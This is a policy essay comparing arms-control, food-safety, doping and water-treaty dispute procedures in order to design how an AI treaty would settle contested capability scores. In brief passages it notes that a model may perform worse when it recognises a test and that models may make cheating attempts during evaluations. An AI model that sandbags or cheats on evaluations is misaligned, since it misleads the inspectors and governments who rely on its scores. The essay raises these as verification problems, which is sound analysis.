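Bomb designers can't predict yields exactly either. During the negotiations, the Soviet side pointed out that a weapon designed for 145 kilotons might turn out more powerful than expected, according to the Nuclear Museum. The two governments therefore recorded an understanding, which American officials called the "whoops" clause. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

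The clause excuses a real but unintended excess, whereas a guard band allows for measurement error. The negotiators left "slight" undefined, and the clause gives no way to establish intent. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a speed limit and judged that it would take a measurement of about 180 to 190 kilotons to call a violation likely, though the treaty specified no such figure.

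AI developers have a similar difficulty, because they can't know a model's score before training it. If crossing the threshold only triggers a duty to report and secure the model, an accidental crossing isn't a breach. A treaty that banned training models above a certain score would need something like the whoops clause, preferably one that defines "slight" in percentage points and sets a deadline for securing the model.

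### Measuring at each other's test sites

To correct the geological bias, the treaty's original protocol required each country to give the other geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and senators held back from ratifying partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The countries exchanged the data in June 1988, more than 12 years after they began observing the limit. Parties to an AI treaty should complete their inter-site trial before they ratify, because doubts about measurement might otherwise delay ratification and, with it, the trial meant to address those doubts.

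In August and September 1988 the two countries carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. In the American method, called CORRTEX, technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed and short-circuited more and more of the cable, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast this happened. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists could calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock.

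Seismologists also used the Soviet explosion to check their methods. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves, using calibration curves derived before the experiment.

On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol. Either country could now measure the other's larger tests directly:

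| Type of test | Rights of the other country |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | On-site inspection, including of the rock and the cavity |
| Above 50 kilotons | Shock-wave measurement on site and seismic stations inside the testing country |

These levels made it harder to hide a test above 150 kilotons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) explains that a country muffling such a test now had to make it look smaller than about 35 kilotons, since anything larger would bring inspectors. Early notification could also make cheating harder in an AI treaty. A developer that lowered its score to avoid full restrictions would have to get below 56.6% to escape attention altogether.

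The committee could rule out major Soviet violations. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, and saw no clear military reason for such breaches. Better geological knowledge, new methods and on-site calibration had lowered American estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and ratification followed in December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the success of the joint experiment for this outcome.

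Van der Vink and Paine think politics explains most of the delay. President Carter had set the treaty aside because he wanted to ban all tests, while the Reagan administration feared that ratification would lead to such a ban. Neither author was neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near Soviet test sites. But the intelligence committee, which had access to secret evidence, also ruled out large violations. Throughout the dispute, each government judged the other's compliance for itself, and no neutral body could overrule it. Seismologists narrowed the dispute considerably, but it ended only when both governments wanted the treaty in force.

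### Commissions of two

The 1990 protocol also created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two countries could discuss problems and agree on changes to the measurement rules. Similar bodies had existed since 1972, when the countries set up a Standing Consultative Commission for their missile treaties.

Such commissions are useful for technical questions that neither side wants to turn into a public quarrel. But they have no casting vote, so they can't settle a dispute if neither side gives way. Either side can also keep a commission from meeting. In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the commission for New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty.

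Technical changes can also change what the parties agreed to. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence worried that the test ban commission might alter essential monitoring rights without the Senate's consent, and asked for a condition to prevent this. An AI commission that could change the token budget or the grader would have similar power, because either change can move a model's score across the threshold. The parties could let the commission make corrections that shift scores by no more than run-to-run variation, and require a formal amendment for anything larger.

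### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors use a form of bookkeeping. For each accounting period, they calculate material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and finds 507 kg at the end. According to its books, it should have 510 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Theft could explain the difference, but so could residue in the pipes, unmeasured waste or errors in weighing and chemical analysis.

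Statisticians combine the errors of all these measurements into a standard error, σ. If σ is 2 kg in this invented example, a MUF of 3 kg is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable. Inspectors also measure a sample of items themselves and compare the results with the operator's. They commonly investigate differences above three standard errors, a stricter standard of proof than the 95% limits used for AI scores in earlier sections.

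The IAEA's international target values prevent an operator from excusing a large MUF (material unaccounted for) with careless measurements. For each method and type of material, they list the random and systematic errors that a competent laboratory should be able to achieve under ordinary working conditions. These errors range from around 0.1% for the best laboratory chemistry to several percent or more for portable radiation detectors. Experts revise the values as methods improve, based on how real laboratories perform. An AI inspectorate could publish similar values for each kind of test and revise them after its inter-site trials.

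Even good measurements leave a large uncertainty at a large plant. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of throughput for plutonium reprocessing. For a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year, the standard error would be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss were at least about 260 kg. The agency therefore also relies on seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

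When a difference exceeds its limit, inspectors check the records, repeat measurements and ask the operator to explain. If doubts remain, the IAEA can request a special inspection. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides what the discrepancy means and can demand urgent action and report the country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows arbitration of many disputes, but not of a Board finding that it can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

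Access and trust matter a great deal when measurements are contested. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had 206 kg less plutonium than its records predicted after 25 years of operation. The authorities later cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg by accounting for plutonium in waste and for radioactive decay. The IAEA did not find that Japan had diverted any.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium. The IAEA's chemical analyses suggested that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. The agency requested a special inspection in February 1993, less than a year after inspections began, and North Korea refused. In April the IAEA's Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The IAEA reached its technical judgement quickly, but the crisis eased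 only after a political deal with the United States in 1994, which postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already separated.

Japan's shortfall was far larger in kilograms than North Korea's, but inspectors could follow the material through the plant. North Korea's discrepancy was alarming because the state blocked the inspection that might have explained it. An AI treaty should likewise respond more firmly to a refusal to provide logs or the frozen model than to an unexplained difference in scores.

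### Split samples and approved laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) usually needs to know which chemical is present, rather than how much. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country may keep part of every sample that inspectors take, or collect a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis. If inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine them, so no single laboratory decides the result.

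The OPCW's own laboratory codes the samples so the analysts don't know where they came from. It also sends blanks, which should contain no relevant chemical, and controls, to which it has added a known one. These reveal contamination or poor analysis.

To become designated, a laboratory must pass proficiency tests. It typically has 15 days to find and identify chemicals hidden in realistic samples, and must confirm each identification with two different analytical techniques. It fails the test if it reports a chemical that isn't there. Over its three most recent tests, it needs at least two As and a B. A laboratory that falls below this loses its right to analyse official samples, sometimes only temporarily. An AI treaty could be as strict about its test sites, but they would have to pass by reporting scores within an accepted range instead of by matching a list of correct answers.

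The OPCW used the procedure in a prominent case in 2018, after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia within ten days and then invited the OPCW to confirm what the poison was. OPCW experts collected their own samples in late March, and designated laboratories analysed them. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that the substance, a chemical used to make BZ, came from a control sample that its own laboratory had prepared as a quality check. If an AI inspectorate gives sites disguised models with known scores, it should deposit a sealed list of them beforehand so that it can later prove which results were checks.

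The analysis took about three weeks and clearly identified the poison, but not the attacker. Governments had begun expelling diplomats before the results arrived. The Convention also allows challenge inspections, which let one country demand a search of another's site at short notice, but no country has ever requested one. Accusing another government is politically damaging, and an inspection that finds nothing may embarrass the accuser. A right to retest AI models may go unused for the same reasons if states must make a formal accusation to use it.

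### Small excesses in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal set limits on Iran's stocks of nuclear material. Iran could keep 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need, until it had rebuilt its reactor at Arak. It could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. IAEA inspectors measured the stocks, and the deal allowed no margin for measurement error. Iran exceeded these limits by very small amounts:

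| Date | Limit | Measured stock | Excess | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 130 tonnes of heavy water | 130.9 tonnes | 0.7% | Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad within about a week |
| November 2016 | 130 tonnes of heavy water | 130.1 tonnes | 0.1% | Iran shipped 11 tonnes abroad within about a month |
| July 2019 | 202.8 kg of enriched uranium | 205.0 kg | 1.1% | Iran went on to exceed other limits |

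Nobody seriously disputed the measurements. Iran argued in 2016 that the nuclear deal only "estimated" its heavy-water needs at 130 tonnes, so 130 tonnes wasn't a strict limit. The other governments disagreed but didn't start formal proceedings, because Iran was open about the excess and soon removed it. In 2019 Iran deliberately exceeded the uranium limit in response to the American withdrawal from the deal the year before. The excess was only about 1%, but it signalled that Iran would no longer keep to the limits.

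The Joint Commission, made up of Iran, six other countries and the EU, interpreted the deal and could also change what counted towards a limit. In January 2017 it decided that some enriched uranium stuck in the pipes of a processing plant was unrecoverable and therefore didn't count. By February the official stock had fallen to 101.7 kg. The decision was technically reasonable, since nobody could easily use that uranium. But the Commission had kept some earlier interpretations confidential until December 2016, and critics called them secret exemptions. Parties to an AI agreement will face similar questions when they decide whether broken tasks or cheating attempts count towards a score, and they should publish their answers before anyone knows which side will benefit.

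The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle a formal complaint, and foreign ministers could take another 15. The parties could extend either period by consensus. A three-member advisory board could then give a non-binding opinion within 15 days, and the Commission had five days to consider it. If the dispute was still unresolved, the complaining state could stop performing its own obligations and notify the Security Council. UN sanctions on Iran would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a deadlock would favour the complaining state.

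Even these deadlines didn't produce a quick result. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure in January 2020, after larger Iranian breaches, and the participants extended the time for talks. The three countries notified the Security Council only in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The evidence had also become weaker. After Iran stopped implementing the deal's monitoring measures in February 2021, the IAEA could only estimate the total stock of enriched uranium, and it lost access to the stock altogether after the military strikes of June 2025. Governments chose when to act on the inspectors' reports, and for years they preferred to negotiate.

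### What does not carry over to AI scores

A bomb releases the same amount of energy whether scientists measure it with a seismometer or a cable, so if two methods give different yields, at least one is wrong. Because they measure the same quantity, three independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of 2, can together estimate a yield to within a factor of 1.5. AI scores don't measure a single physical quantity in this way. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and both scores may correctly describe what the model did with the harness it had. An average of the scores from three scaffolds would not describe any actual system.

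Seismologists could also correct their formula against a known yield. Analysis of the radioactive debris gives a yield to within about 10%, and the two countries could have exploded a device of known yield at each test site. The parties to an AI treaty have no model of certified ability to check their protocol against, so if they disagree about whether it misses a dangerous ability, they are partly disagreeing about what they meant to regulate.

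Nuclear accounting works because stealing 10 kg of plutonium leaves the plant with 10 kg less. Copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so an inspectorate can't use a stock balance to detect the theft. A model may also perform worse when it recognises a test, a problem inspectors don't face when they weigh plutonium.

AI testers can repeat a disputed test, an advantage the seismologists of the 1980s lacked. Each Soviet explosion happened only once, so analysts argued for years over old recordings. An inspectorate with a frozen model can run the same test again, changing one setting at a time to see whether the disagreement disappears.

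## How trade, sport and water-sharing rules handle contested measurements

Disputes over measurements in trade, sport and water-sharing can go to a judge or expert with the power to overrule the parties, which the arms control commissions lacked. None of the procedures below involves AI. They differ in what the decision-maker may examine. For instance, a food laboratory checks only a measurement, while a sports court can also consider whether the limit is sound.

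### Rejected food shipments

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, sets international food standards. Its 2009 guidelines, now numbered CXG 70, cover cases where an importing country's laboratory finds that a shipment breaks a limit and the exporting country's laboratory finds that it doesn't. In August 2026 the UN's food agency, FAO, still listed the 2009 text as the latest version, although Codex had revised its related guidelines on measurement uncertainty in 2021 and on sampling in 2023.

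Cuba adopted the text unchanged as Oficina Nacional de Normalización's *Directrices para la solución de controversias sobre los resultados (de ensayos) analíticos* (2012). Both countries must agree to use the procedure, and their laboratories must have quality controls and validated methods. On arrival, the importing country takes a representative sample and divides it into three essentially identical parts. Each laboratory reports its result as a ± U, where U is twice the standard uncertainty. If the verdicts conflict, the countries go through these steps:

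1. They exchange raw data, calculations, repeat measurements, quality-control charts and proficiency-test results. Each then reviews its own verdict, and if they now agree, the dispute ends without a new analysis.
2. If they don't, a laboratory analyses one of the reserve parts. Either the importing country's laboratory does this in front of an expert from the exporting country, or the exporting country chooses another laboratory.
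3. They compare this result with the importing country's first one. If the difference is smaller than √(U₁² + U₂²), the importing country's original verdict stands.
4. If the dispute continues, a third laboratory analyses what is left of the sample. Its result alone decides, and the countries discard the two earlier ones. They should choose this laboratory together, but the importing country may choose if they can't agree.

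Suppose the limit for a contaminant is 0.10 mg/kg. The importing country measures 0.12 ± 0.03, and a test of the reserve part gives 0.09 ± 0.03. The two results differ by 0.03, which is less than the critical difference of 0.042, so the shipment stays rejected even though the second result is under the limit. The comparison only tests whether the importing country's measurement is credible.

In the reference case, each site's U is about 4.1 points, so the critical difference is 5.8, which is more than the 5.0 points between the two scores. If the inspectorate had the importing country's role, its 62.0% would stand and the duty would apply. If the host party had that role, its 57.0% would stand and the duty wouldn't apply. Favoring the importing country's result makes some sense for food, because its own people will eat the food. An AI model may affect every party, so it is less obvious whose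 first result should prevail.

A laboratory can protect its first result by claiming a larger measurement uncertainty (U), just as a party that sets its own tolerance can protect its result by choosing a wide one. The required quality controls limit this problem but don't remove it.

The final text sets no fixed deadline. When the committee discussed a draft in 2008, the United States and other countries wanted a timeline because stored food can lose its value. The final text calls only for the process to take the shortest possible time, and suggests running the data exchange and the second analysis in parallel when food is perishable.

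The guidelines also exclude microbiological tests and disputes over sampling. Two parts of a shipment may differ, or a sample may change in storage, and then comparing laboratories can't show what the rest of the shipment contains. Testing a frozen model avoids this problem.

### Scientific experts before WTO panels

Food disputes can also reach the World Trade Organization (WTO), where one government challenges another's import rules. A panel, usually of three people, hears the case, and few panellists are scientists. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a panel facing scientific questions should seek advice from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties. Panels have usually sent written questions to individual scientists and then questioned them at a meeting with both governments. The experts only advise, and the panel writes the ruling.

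In 1998 the WTO ruled against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef because the EU hadn't based it on an adequate risk assessment, and the United States and Canada then imposed retaliatory tariffs. In 2003 the EU adopted a revised ban, which it said rested on new evidence, and demanded an end to the tariffs. A new panel consulted six scientists, who disagreed on whether the EU's evidence supported a cancer risk from residues of one hormone, oestradiol-17β, in meat. The panel weighed their answers, largely followed the sceptics and ruled against the EU in March 2008.

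The WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding in October. It held that a panel may not carry out its own risk assessment or decide which science is best. A panel may check whether a government's scientific basis comes from a qualified and respected source, whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, and whether the conclusions are strong enough to support the measure. The source can represent a minority view, as long as it meets the standards of reputable science. The panel had exceeded this role by treating the disagreement among its experts as its own to settle.

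The Appellate Body also objected to two of the six experts. Both had worked on the international assessments the EU was disputing, so they were in effect judging criticism of their own work. An AI treaty would have the same problem if the people who designed its protocol advised on whether the protocol misses a dangerous ability. This might be hard to avoid, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them will have worked on the protocol.

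The Appellate Body could not decide whether the revised ban was justified because the panel hadn't made the necessary findings. The EU and the United States settled their part of the dispute in 2009 with a deal on tariffs and a quota for beef from untreated cattle. The panel had taken about three years, although WTO rules set a normal limit of six months and a maximum of nine.

Deferring to respectable science suits a case about whether a government may take a precaution, but it would be much less useful for choosing between two scores. If the host party and the inspectorate both had qualified staff and coherent reasoning, a panel with these limited powers would have no basis for preferring either 57.0% or 62.0%.

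### A positive test with an unproven limit

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave a blood sample in January 2011. A laboratory in Cologne tested it for synthetic growth hormone. The body naturally makes several forms of growth hormone, while the drug contains only one, so doping raises the ratio of that form to the others. The laboratory measured the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies. Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* gives these values:

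| | Decision limit | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

A violation required both samples to exceed both limits, and all four ratios did. The International Ski Federation banned Veerpalu for three years. Its doping panel checked whether the laboratory had followed the rules, but said it could not review a method that WADA had approved.

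Veerpalu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. According to a media release from the court, he argued that the test and its limits were invalid, that the laboratory wasn't accredited for it, that the testers had applied it improperly and that his individual circumstances made a positive result meaningless. The three arbitrators examined the science, found that the test reliably detects growth-hormone abuse and rejected his challenges to its reliability. For example, he had pointed out that the kits were labelled "for research only", but hadn't shown how this could lead to a false positive.

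WADA claimed that 99.99% of clean athletes would score below the decision limits. The federation had to prove this to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It failed to do so for three connected reasons.

The first was missing records. WADA had left some samples out of its studies because it suspected doping or considered the results atypical. Veerpalu argued that some of these samples might have had naturally high values, in which case excluding them would make the limits too low. The arbitrators couldn't tell which samples WADA had excluded, or why, so they couldn't reconstruct the limits. They recommended that future studies document each exclusion separately and give the reason for it.

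The studies were also small. WADA had found that athletes of African origin tended to have higher ratios than white athletes, so it calculated the limits from the African men in its first study, 45 for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2. On average, only one athlete in 10,000 is above the 99.99% point, so WADA had to extrapolate from a statistical model. Even if the logarithms of the ratios followed a normal distribution exactly, a 99.99% limit estimated from 45 people could have a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1 in 500 to 1 in several hundred thousand. WADA had used cautious margins, but the arbitrators still weren't convinced.

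WADA pointed to two later studies that it said confirmed the limits. The second included 1,297 men for Kit 1 but only 352 for Kit 2. WADA had also switched from a lognormal distribution in the first study to a gamma distribution, which fitted the later data better, in the other two. The arbitrators accepted that different data sets can fit different models, but noted that the lognormal model would apparently have produced much higher limits from the later data. A Kit 2 limit just above 2.00 would have cleared Veerpalu.

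WADA's account of its method made things worse. Its science manager, Osquel Barroso, said the published limits came from the lognormal model, and another expert testified that the model also fitted the large later data sets. The federation mentioned the gamma distribution only in response to a second round of written questions. The arbitrators didn't believe anyone had meant to mislead them, but nobody outside WADA had reviewed the calculations.

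In March 2013 the court lifted Veerpalu's ban. It said the limits might turn out to be correct, or even too high. The Columbian's *Olympic ski champion wins doping appeal at CAS* quotes the panel as noting "many factors" that tended to indicate Veerpalu had used the hormone. The appeal therefore succeeded because the evidence for the limits was weak, and it did not establish that he was clean.

The ruling effectively made it impossible to prosecute other cases based on the same test and limits, according to the skiing news site FasterSkier, but this lasted only a short time. WADA had outside statisticians analyse larger sets of samples and published revised limits in 2014, with separate values for men and women. That November, the court considered the new studies and banned the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka over a sample from 2011.

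Parties to an AI treaty can expect a similar challenge the first time a decision limit costs a developer money. Their limits would use 95% confidence, which requires far less extrapolation than 99.99%, but limits based on a trial of perhaps ten sites would still be open to doubt. The parties should therefore publish the trial data, every exclusion and the code used to calculate the limits, and have outsiders check them before the first official test.

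### What a second sample can catch

Doping officers divide each athlete's blood or urine between two sealed containers, called A and B. If the A sample is positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to analyse the B sample and can attend or send an expert. Under the rules in Veerpalu's case, the A result was enough to establish a violation if the athlete waived the B analysis. If the laboratory did analyse the B sample, a ratio under either limit would have ended the case.

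Veerpalu's A and B samples came from the same blood collection, but the Kit 2 ratio was 3.07 in the A sample and 35% lower in the B sample. If the B sample's ratio had been another 16% lower, he would have been cleared despite the A result. The laboratory analysed the B sample about two months after the A sample. WADA argued that any effect of the delay would make a doped athlete look clean, not a clean athlete look doped.

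Testing a second sample protects well against a mix-up, contamination or a careless measurement, but not much against errors that both tests share. The same Cologne laboratory tested both of Veerpalu's samples with the same kinds of kit and compared them with the same limits. The B sample confirmed the A sample, but the case still failed because of the limits. A second test of a frozen AI model at the same site would have the same weakness.

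Attending the second test can also weaken a party's later objections. Veerpalu's expert signed a statement that he had seen no irregularities when the laboratory opened and analysed the B sample. The ski federation's panel later cited that statement when Veerpalu complained about the labels on the kits. If parties to an AI agreement invite each other to observe a retest, they should state whether signing the record waives later objections.

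### One engineer decides on a dam

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and gives Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if the plants store little water. Pakistan, which lies downstream, worries that larger reservoirs and lower gates would let India control when the water arrives.

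Questions about a plant go first to a commission with one member from each country. If the commission can't resolve them, technical "differences" listed in the treaty go to a neutral expert, and other "disputes" go to a seven-member court of arbitration. The expert must be a highly qualified engineer, and the World Bank appoints one if the two governments can't agree. The expert's decision is final on matters within his competence.

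The first case was about Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant that India was building on the Chenab. The World Bank appointed the Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte in May 2005, and he gave his decision in February 2007. One issue was pondage, the water a plant stores to cover variations in demand. India's design had 37.5 million cubic metres, Pakistan calculated that the treaty allowed 6.22 million, and Lafitte set the maximum at 32.56 million. He also required India to lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres and raise the turbine intake by 3 metres. But he accepted the gated spillway, which Pakistan had objected to most.

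Both governments claimed success, and India finished the plant. An engineer could settle much of the case because the treaty set criteria for the calculations and he could inspect the site and the designs. He also had the authority to pick a number neither side had proposed.

But Lafitte also went beyond engineering. He read the 1960 treaty in the light of modern practice and accepted low gates partly because they help flush sediment out of a reservoir. In a separate case over India's Kishenganga plant, a court of arbitration ruled in February 2013 that India generally may not flush out sediment by lowering a reservoir below its dead storage level, the lowest level for normal operation. The court left Lafitte's decision in force for Baglihar but didn't apply his reading to other plants.

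Parties to an AI treaty would face the same difficulty over attempts in which a model cheated. Unless the protocol specifies whether those attempts count towards the score, the answer depends on what the treaty means.

### Two forums for the same dams

Pakistan also objected to technical features of Kishenganga and of Ratle, another plant on the Chenab. *Muddied legal waters of the Indus Treaty*, a Hindustan Times opinion article defending India's position, describes what followed. Pakistan asked for a neutral expert, then withdrew the request and sought arbitration in August 2016. India asked for a neutral expert that October. The World Bank paused both appointments because it feared contradictory outcomes. It completed both in 2022, while acknowledging practical and legal difficulties.

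India argues that the treaty doesn't allow parallel proceedings, and that Pakistan can't turn an engineering question into a legal dispute by relabelling it. The treaty also blocks the steps towards arbitration while an expert is dealing with a difference. The court rejected India's objections in 2023, and India has never taken part in its proceedings. In January 2025 the neutral expert, Michel Lino, found that he too was competent to decide the questions before him.

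After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". The court continued without India. In May 2026 it issued an award on maximum pondage, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*. A neutral expert had also calculated pondage for Baglihar, so the two forums' work can easily overlap.

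On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. It found that India's allegations about terrorism, even if true, wouldn't amount to a material breach, because the treaty doesn't deal with terrorism or the use of force (Daily Sabah, *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*). Ziegler (2026), in *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*, called the ruling a "monumental win" for Pakistan. India replied that the court had no jurisdiction and that its rulings would not affect Indian projects.

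The court also issued an interim order on Ratle that bars India from pouring concrete above certain levels in the dam wall and power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. Work below those levels can continue, and the court refused two other measures that Pakistan wanted. The order is a sensible way to keep a technical question open. Pouring concrete, like publishing a model's weights, is irreversible, so a later decision on the height of the intake would mean little.

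Reports conflict on whether the expert will ever issue that decision. The Indian Express says the expert's process was discontinued after India's announcement in 2025. *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026) quotes a statement in which the court says it expects the final decision in July 2027. The court's statement is probably more reliable, since its order depends on that date. More than ten years after Pakistan first objected, neither forum has produced a result that both governments accept.

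### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Binding force | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex guidelines | Two countries' laboratories disagree about a shipment | The two authorities, then a third laboratory | None fixed | Apply only if both countries agree to use them | An imprecise first result is harder to overturn |
| WTO panel with experts | A government challenges another's import rule | The panel; the experts only advise | Six to nine months; about three years in the hormones case | Binding once the WTO adopts the report | The panel chose between experts when it should have reviewed the EU's reasoning |
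| B sample | The A sample is positive and the athlete asks | The laboratory | Set by the federation, which made an exception for Veerpalu | A result under either limit ended a growth-hormone case | Repeats errors shared by both tests |
| Court of Arbitration for Sport | An appeal against a doping decision | Usually three arbitrators | 21 days to appeal; Veerpalu's case took 18 months | Binding, with limited review by Swiss courts | Nobody had independently checked the limits beforehand |
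| Indus neutral expert | A listed technical difference | One engineer | None fixed; Baglihar took 21 months | Final on matters within the expert's competence | Engineering and treaty interpretation overlap |
| Indus court of arbitration | A dispute outside the expert's role | Seven arbitrators | None fixed | Binding under the treaty, but India rejects the current court | It runs in parallel with the expert and without India |

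The procedures would also lead to different outcomes in the reference case. Under the Codex rule, the inspectorate's 62.0% would stand if the inspectorate had the importing country's role. Under the burden of proof in Veerpalu's case, the inspectorate would have to establish that the model is over the threshold, and an average of 59.5% wouldn't do that. A neutral expert with Lafitte's powers could run a new test and set a score that neither party had reported, such as 60.8%.

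## Designing the dispute step for AI scores

An AI treaty could borrow from these older procedures, but it would have to adapt them to a test that takes weeks and a product that may be on the market for only a few months. Existing AI treaty proposals offer limited help because most tie duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, not to a capability score.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed training limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Outsiders can detect and count computation more easily than they can measure a model's ability. But people disagree about whether to count only the first stage of training or later stages too, so two parties could get different totals from the same records.

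Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models above a computation limit. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A network with that power would need a rule for cases where two institutes reach opposite conclusions.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines when a treaty should relax its limits but gives no procedure for disputed measurements. He prefers limits on computation, partly because nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate gaming. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Even with good audits, someone has to decide between two that conflict.

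### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed dispute article is in an agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would run tests and coordinate inspections.

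Under Article XI, a dispute goes through three stages:

1. A state that doubts another's compliance notifies that state, the Director-General and the Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If this doesn't resolve the issue, the first state can ask the Council to help adjudicate, and can request an inspection. The Council can have the Technical Body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
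3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes.

The article borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. They hope the Council will rule fast enough for states to wait for its decision before taking Protective Actions on their own.

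However, the deadlines cover only the first exchange of messages. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's ruling, so a state could get an answer in five days and then wait years for a decision, as the European governments did with Iran.

The Council must also approve inspections by consensus, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. If an AI treaty required consensus for retests, a host party on the treaty's council could block a retest.

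Neither Article XI nor the article on testing models covers what happens when two scores conflict. The Technical Body would test models to find out whether the treaty's computation limits need changing, so a high score wouldn't directly put a duty on the developer. States might receive only a summary of the results, which wouldn't let them check the grading. The United States and China, however, would receive everything the Technical Body has, and each would also run its own verification. The draft therefore provides for two separate judgements of the same evidence but has no technical procedure for reconciling them.

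In a score dispute, the five-day deadline would give a site enough time to hand over its settings and logs, but far too little to run a careful new test.

### Who sits on the panel

In the MIRI draft, the Technical Body advises and the Council decides. It would be better for a separate technical panel to decide disputed scores, because Council members represent governments, including those most likely to be a host party or its rival, and have reasons to prefer one score over another.

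The panel should answer only questions about the test, such as whether a site followed the protocol, which attempts count and which corrections to make. It shouldn't decide whether a model is "safe". Scholefield and colleagues cite UK AISI's view that current evaluations can't certify safety.

Panels could have three members: an engineer who runs AI evaluations, a statistician and a lawyer. The lawyer is there because, as with the Indus dams, a technical question can depend on what the treaty means. With ten parties, each could nominate two or three people for a standing list. Each party could strike a few names from the list once a year, but during a dispute the only ground for objecting to a name would be a conflict of interest. The inspectorate would then draw one eligible person from each profession by lot.

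MIRI's draft requires both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve each inspector. This might make the inspectors' findings more acceptable, but either state could delay the process by rejecting one candidate after another. Agreeing on a list of inspectors beforehand removes most of that problem.

Members shouldn't be citizens of either state in the dispute, or have worked in the past three years for the developer or a direct competitor. They also shouldn't judge a protocol they helped write, which is the kind of conflict that arose in the WTO's hormones case. These rules exclude many of the best-qualified people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Excluded experts could still give evidence, as long as they disclosed their interests and both sides could question them.

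### Access to secret material

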